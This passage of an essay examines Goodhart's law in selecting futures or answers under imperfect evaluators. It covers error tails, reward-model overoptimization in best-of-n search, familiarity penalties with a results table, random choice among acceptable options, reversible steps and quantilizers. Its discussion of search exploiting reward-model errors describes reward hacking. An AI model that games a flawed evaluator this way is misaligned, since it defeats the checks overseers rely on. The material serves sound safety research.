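Top scorers can end up worse than average only if the error depends on value; otherwise they fall back to average at worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the largest errors tend to go to the least valuable options. In one version, once the threshold for selection is very high, doubling it cuts the average value of the selected options to about a quarter of what it was. They reserve the term "strong" Goodhart's law for cases like this, where value approaches its minimum. A lighter tail makes the result worse in their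 example, so the result doesn't depend only on how heavy the tail is.

Even bell-curve errors can do this if they vary most among bad options. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated such a case with values between about −1.7 and 1.7. With 512 candidates, the winner's average value had fallen by as much as 1.94 from its peak, which made it worse than a random choice.

A small trial may not reveal a fault that could distort a larger search. Gui and colleagues prove a bound which implies that a fault confined to the top 0.1 percent of scores can change the average result of a best-of-10 search by at most 1 percent of the range of possible values. For a best-of-1,000 search, the limit is 63 percent.

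How often this happens in practice is uncertain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Gui and colleagues found few failures among real answers from language models, and all of those failures were in code generation. But these models judged answers to questions, and they may make larger mistakes when judging strange futures.

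Requiring approval under every framing should remove some extreme errors. If each framing had an independent 1 percent chance of making a future look far too good, all ten framings would do so only once in 10²⁰ cases. The remaining errors are mostly ones that every framing shares, such as the evaluator's failure to see what is wrong with the ten million contracts. Limiting the search therefore probably helps more against illegible futures than against dull ones, whose advantage is smaller but steadier.

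### Penalizing the unfamiliar

A search can also stay large but avoid strange candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this on a small language model that wrote up to 512 answers to each question. They trained a second network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error on each answer from that answer's score.

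The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best search size and at 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder math | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

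The penalty helped on all three sets, though the researchers had trained the second network only on grade-school math. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. When an evaluator is very unreliable, choosing familiar options can work better than relying on it.

In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers to a question about laundry was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, on a question about a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first.

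These questions have definite answers, so the results can't show whether the penalty would favor bland futures, though it probably would. Correct answers to grade-school math questions tend to look alike, and an odd one is usually wrong. But if Yudkowsky is right that a successful future would shock people from the present, good futures may look very odd. Future B would look odder than Future C. Even if a search ranked futures by their average score, where B leads C by about 67 to 58, a 10-point penalty for B's strangeness would put C ahead.

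Most changes that shock people are for the worse, so strangeness is still some evidence against a future. But a penalty on strangeness could also miss illegible harms. Each of the ten million contracts might look familiar, so a network that checked them one at a time would find nothing unusual.

### When most acceptable futures are bland

Choosing at random among acceptable futures helps avoid siren worlds because few acceptable futures are siren worlds, but it does much less to avoid bland futures if most acceptable ones are bland. In the earlier model of futures with 10 or 200 features, only about 2 percent of the futures that passed were rich ones with 200 features. Choosing at random, or taking the first acceptable future, would therefore nearly always yield a simple one.

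Choosing at random among the futures that pass the test removes the extra pressure toward blandness that comes from ranking them by their worst-case scores. But the test has already discarded most of the rich futures by then. Drawing 50 acceptable futures at random would give about a two-thirds chance of including at least one rich future, but someone would still have to recognize that it was better.

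A designer could instead sort the acceptable futures into categories, choose a category at random, and then choose a future from it. With two categories, rich and simple, the chance of a rich future would rise from 2 percent to 50 percent. However, this depends on choosing sensible categories. If the designer sorted futures by climate or form of government, nearly every category might still contain mostly simple ones.

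### Reversible steps

People could choose one step at a time instead of a whole future, and keep the ability to undo each step. A society interested in Future B might start with a treatment that adds five years to people's lives, see how they fare, and then decide whether to continue. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone driving to a new city plans a route without planning every movement, trusting their future self to work out the rest. Choosing one step at a time likewise leaves much of the judgment to later people, who will know more about how the earlier steps turned out.

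Suppose 60 percent of steps gain one unit of value and 40 percent lose one. If nobody can undo them, the average gain is 0.2. If people notice every bad step and reverse it, losing only 0.1 instead of 1, the average gain rises to 0.56. If they notice only half of the bad steps, it is 0.38, nearly twice the gain from irreversible steps.

People have to notice the harm while they can still undo it, so they could miss a slow decline like the one in Future D, just as they could in a short trial.

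Choosing in several steps also weakens a quantilizer's guarantee, because the limits on each step multiply. Choosing from the top 10 percent ten times in a row could make a particular sequence of steps ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. To keep any sequence at most ten times as likely, each choice would have to come from the top 79 percent, which is hardly selective. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

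Some good futures are also out of reach. A country can't switch from driving on the left to driving on the right a few towns at a time, because a half-finished switch is worse than either system. Other benefits depend on permanence. A ban on slavery protects people less if the next government can easily repeal it.

Many steps can't be undone. People can stop offering a treatment that extends lives, but withdrawing it from those who already depend on it might kill them. Nobody can undo a birth, and it is very hard to make a society forget a discovery. A strict rule that every step must be reversible would rule out much of what makes Future B worth having, but a society like Future C, which hardly ever changes anything, could easily follow it.
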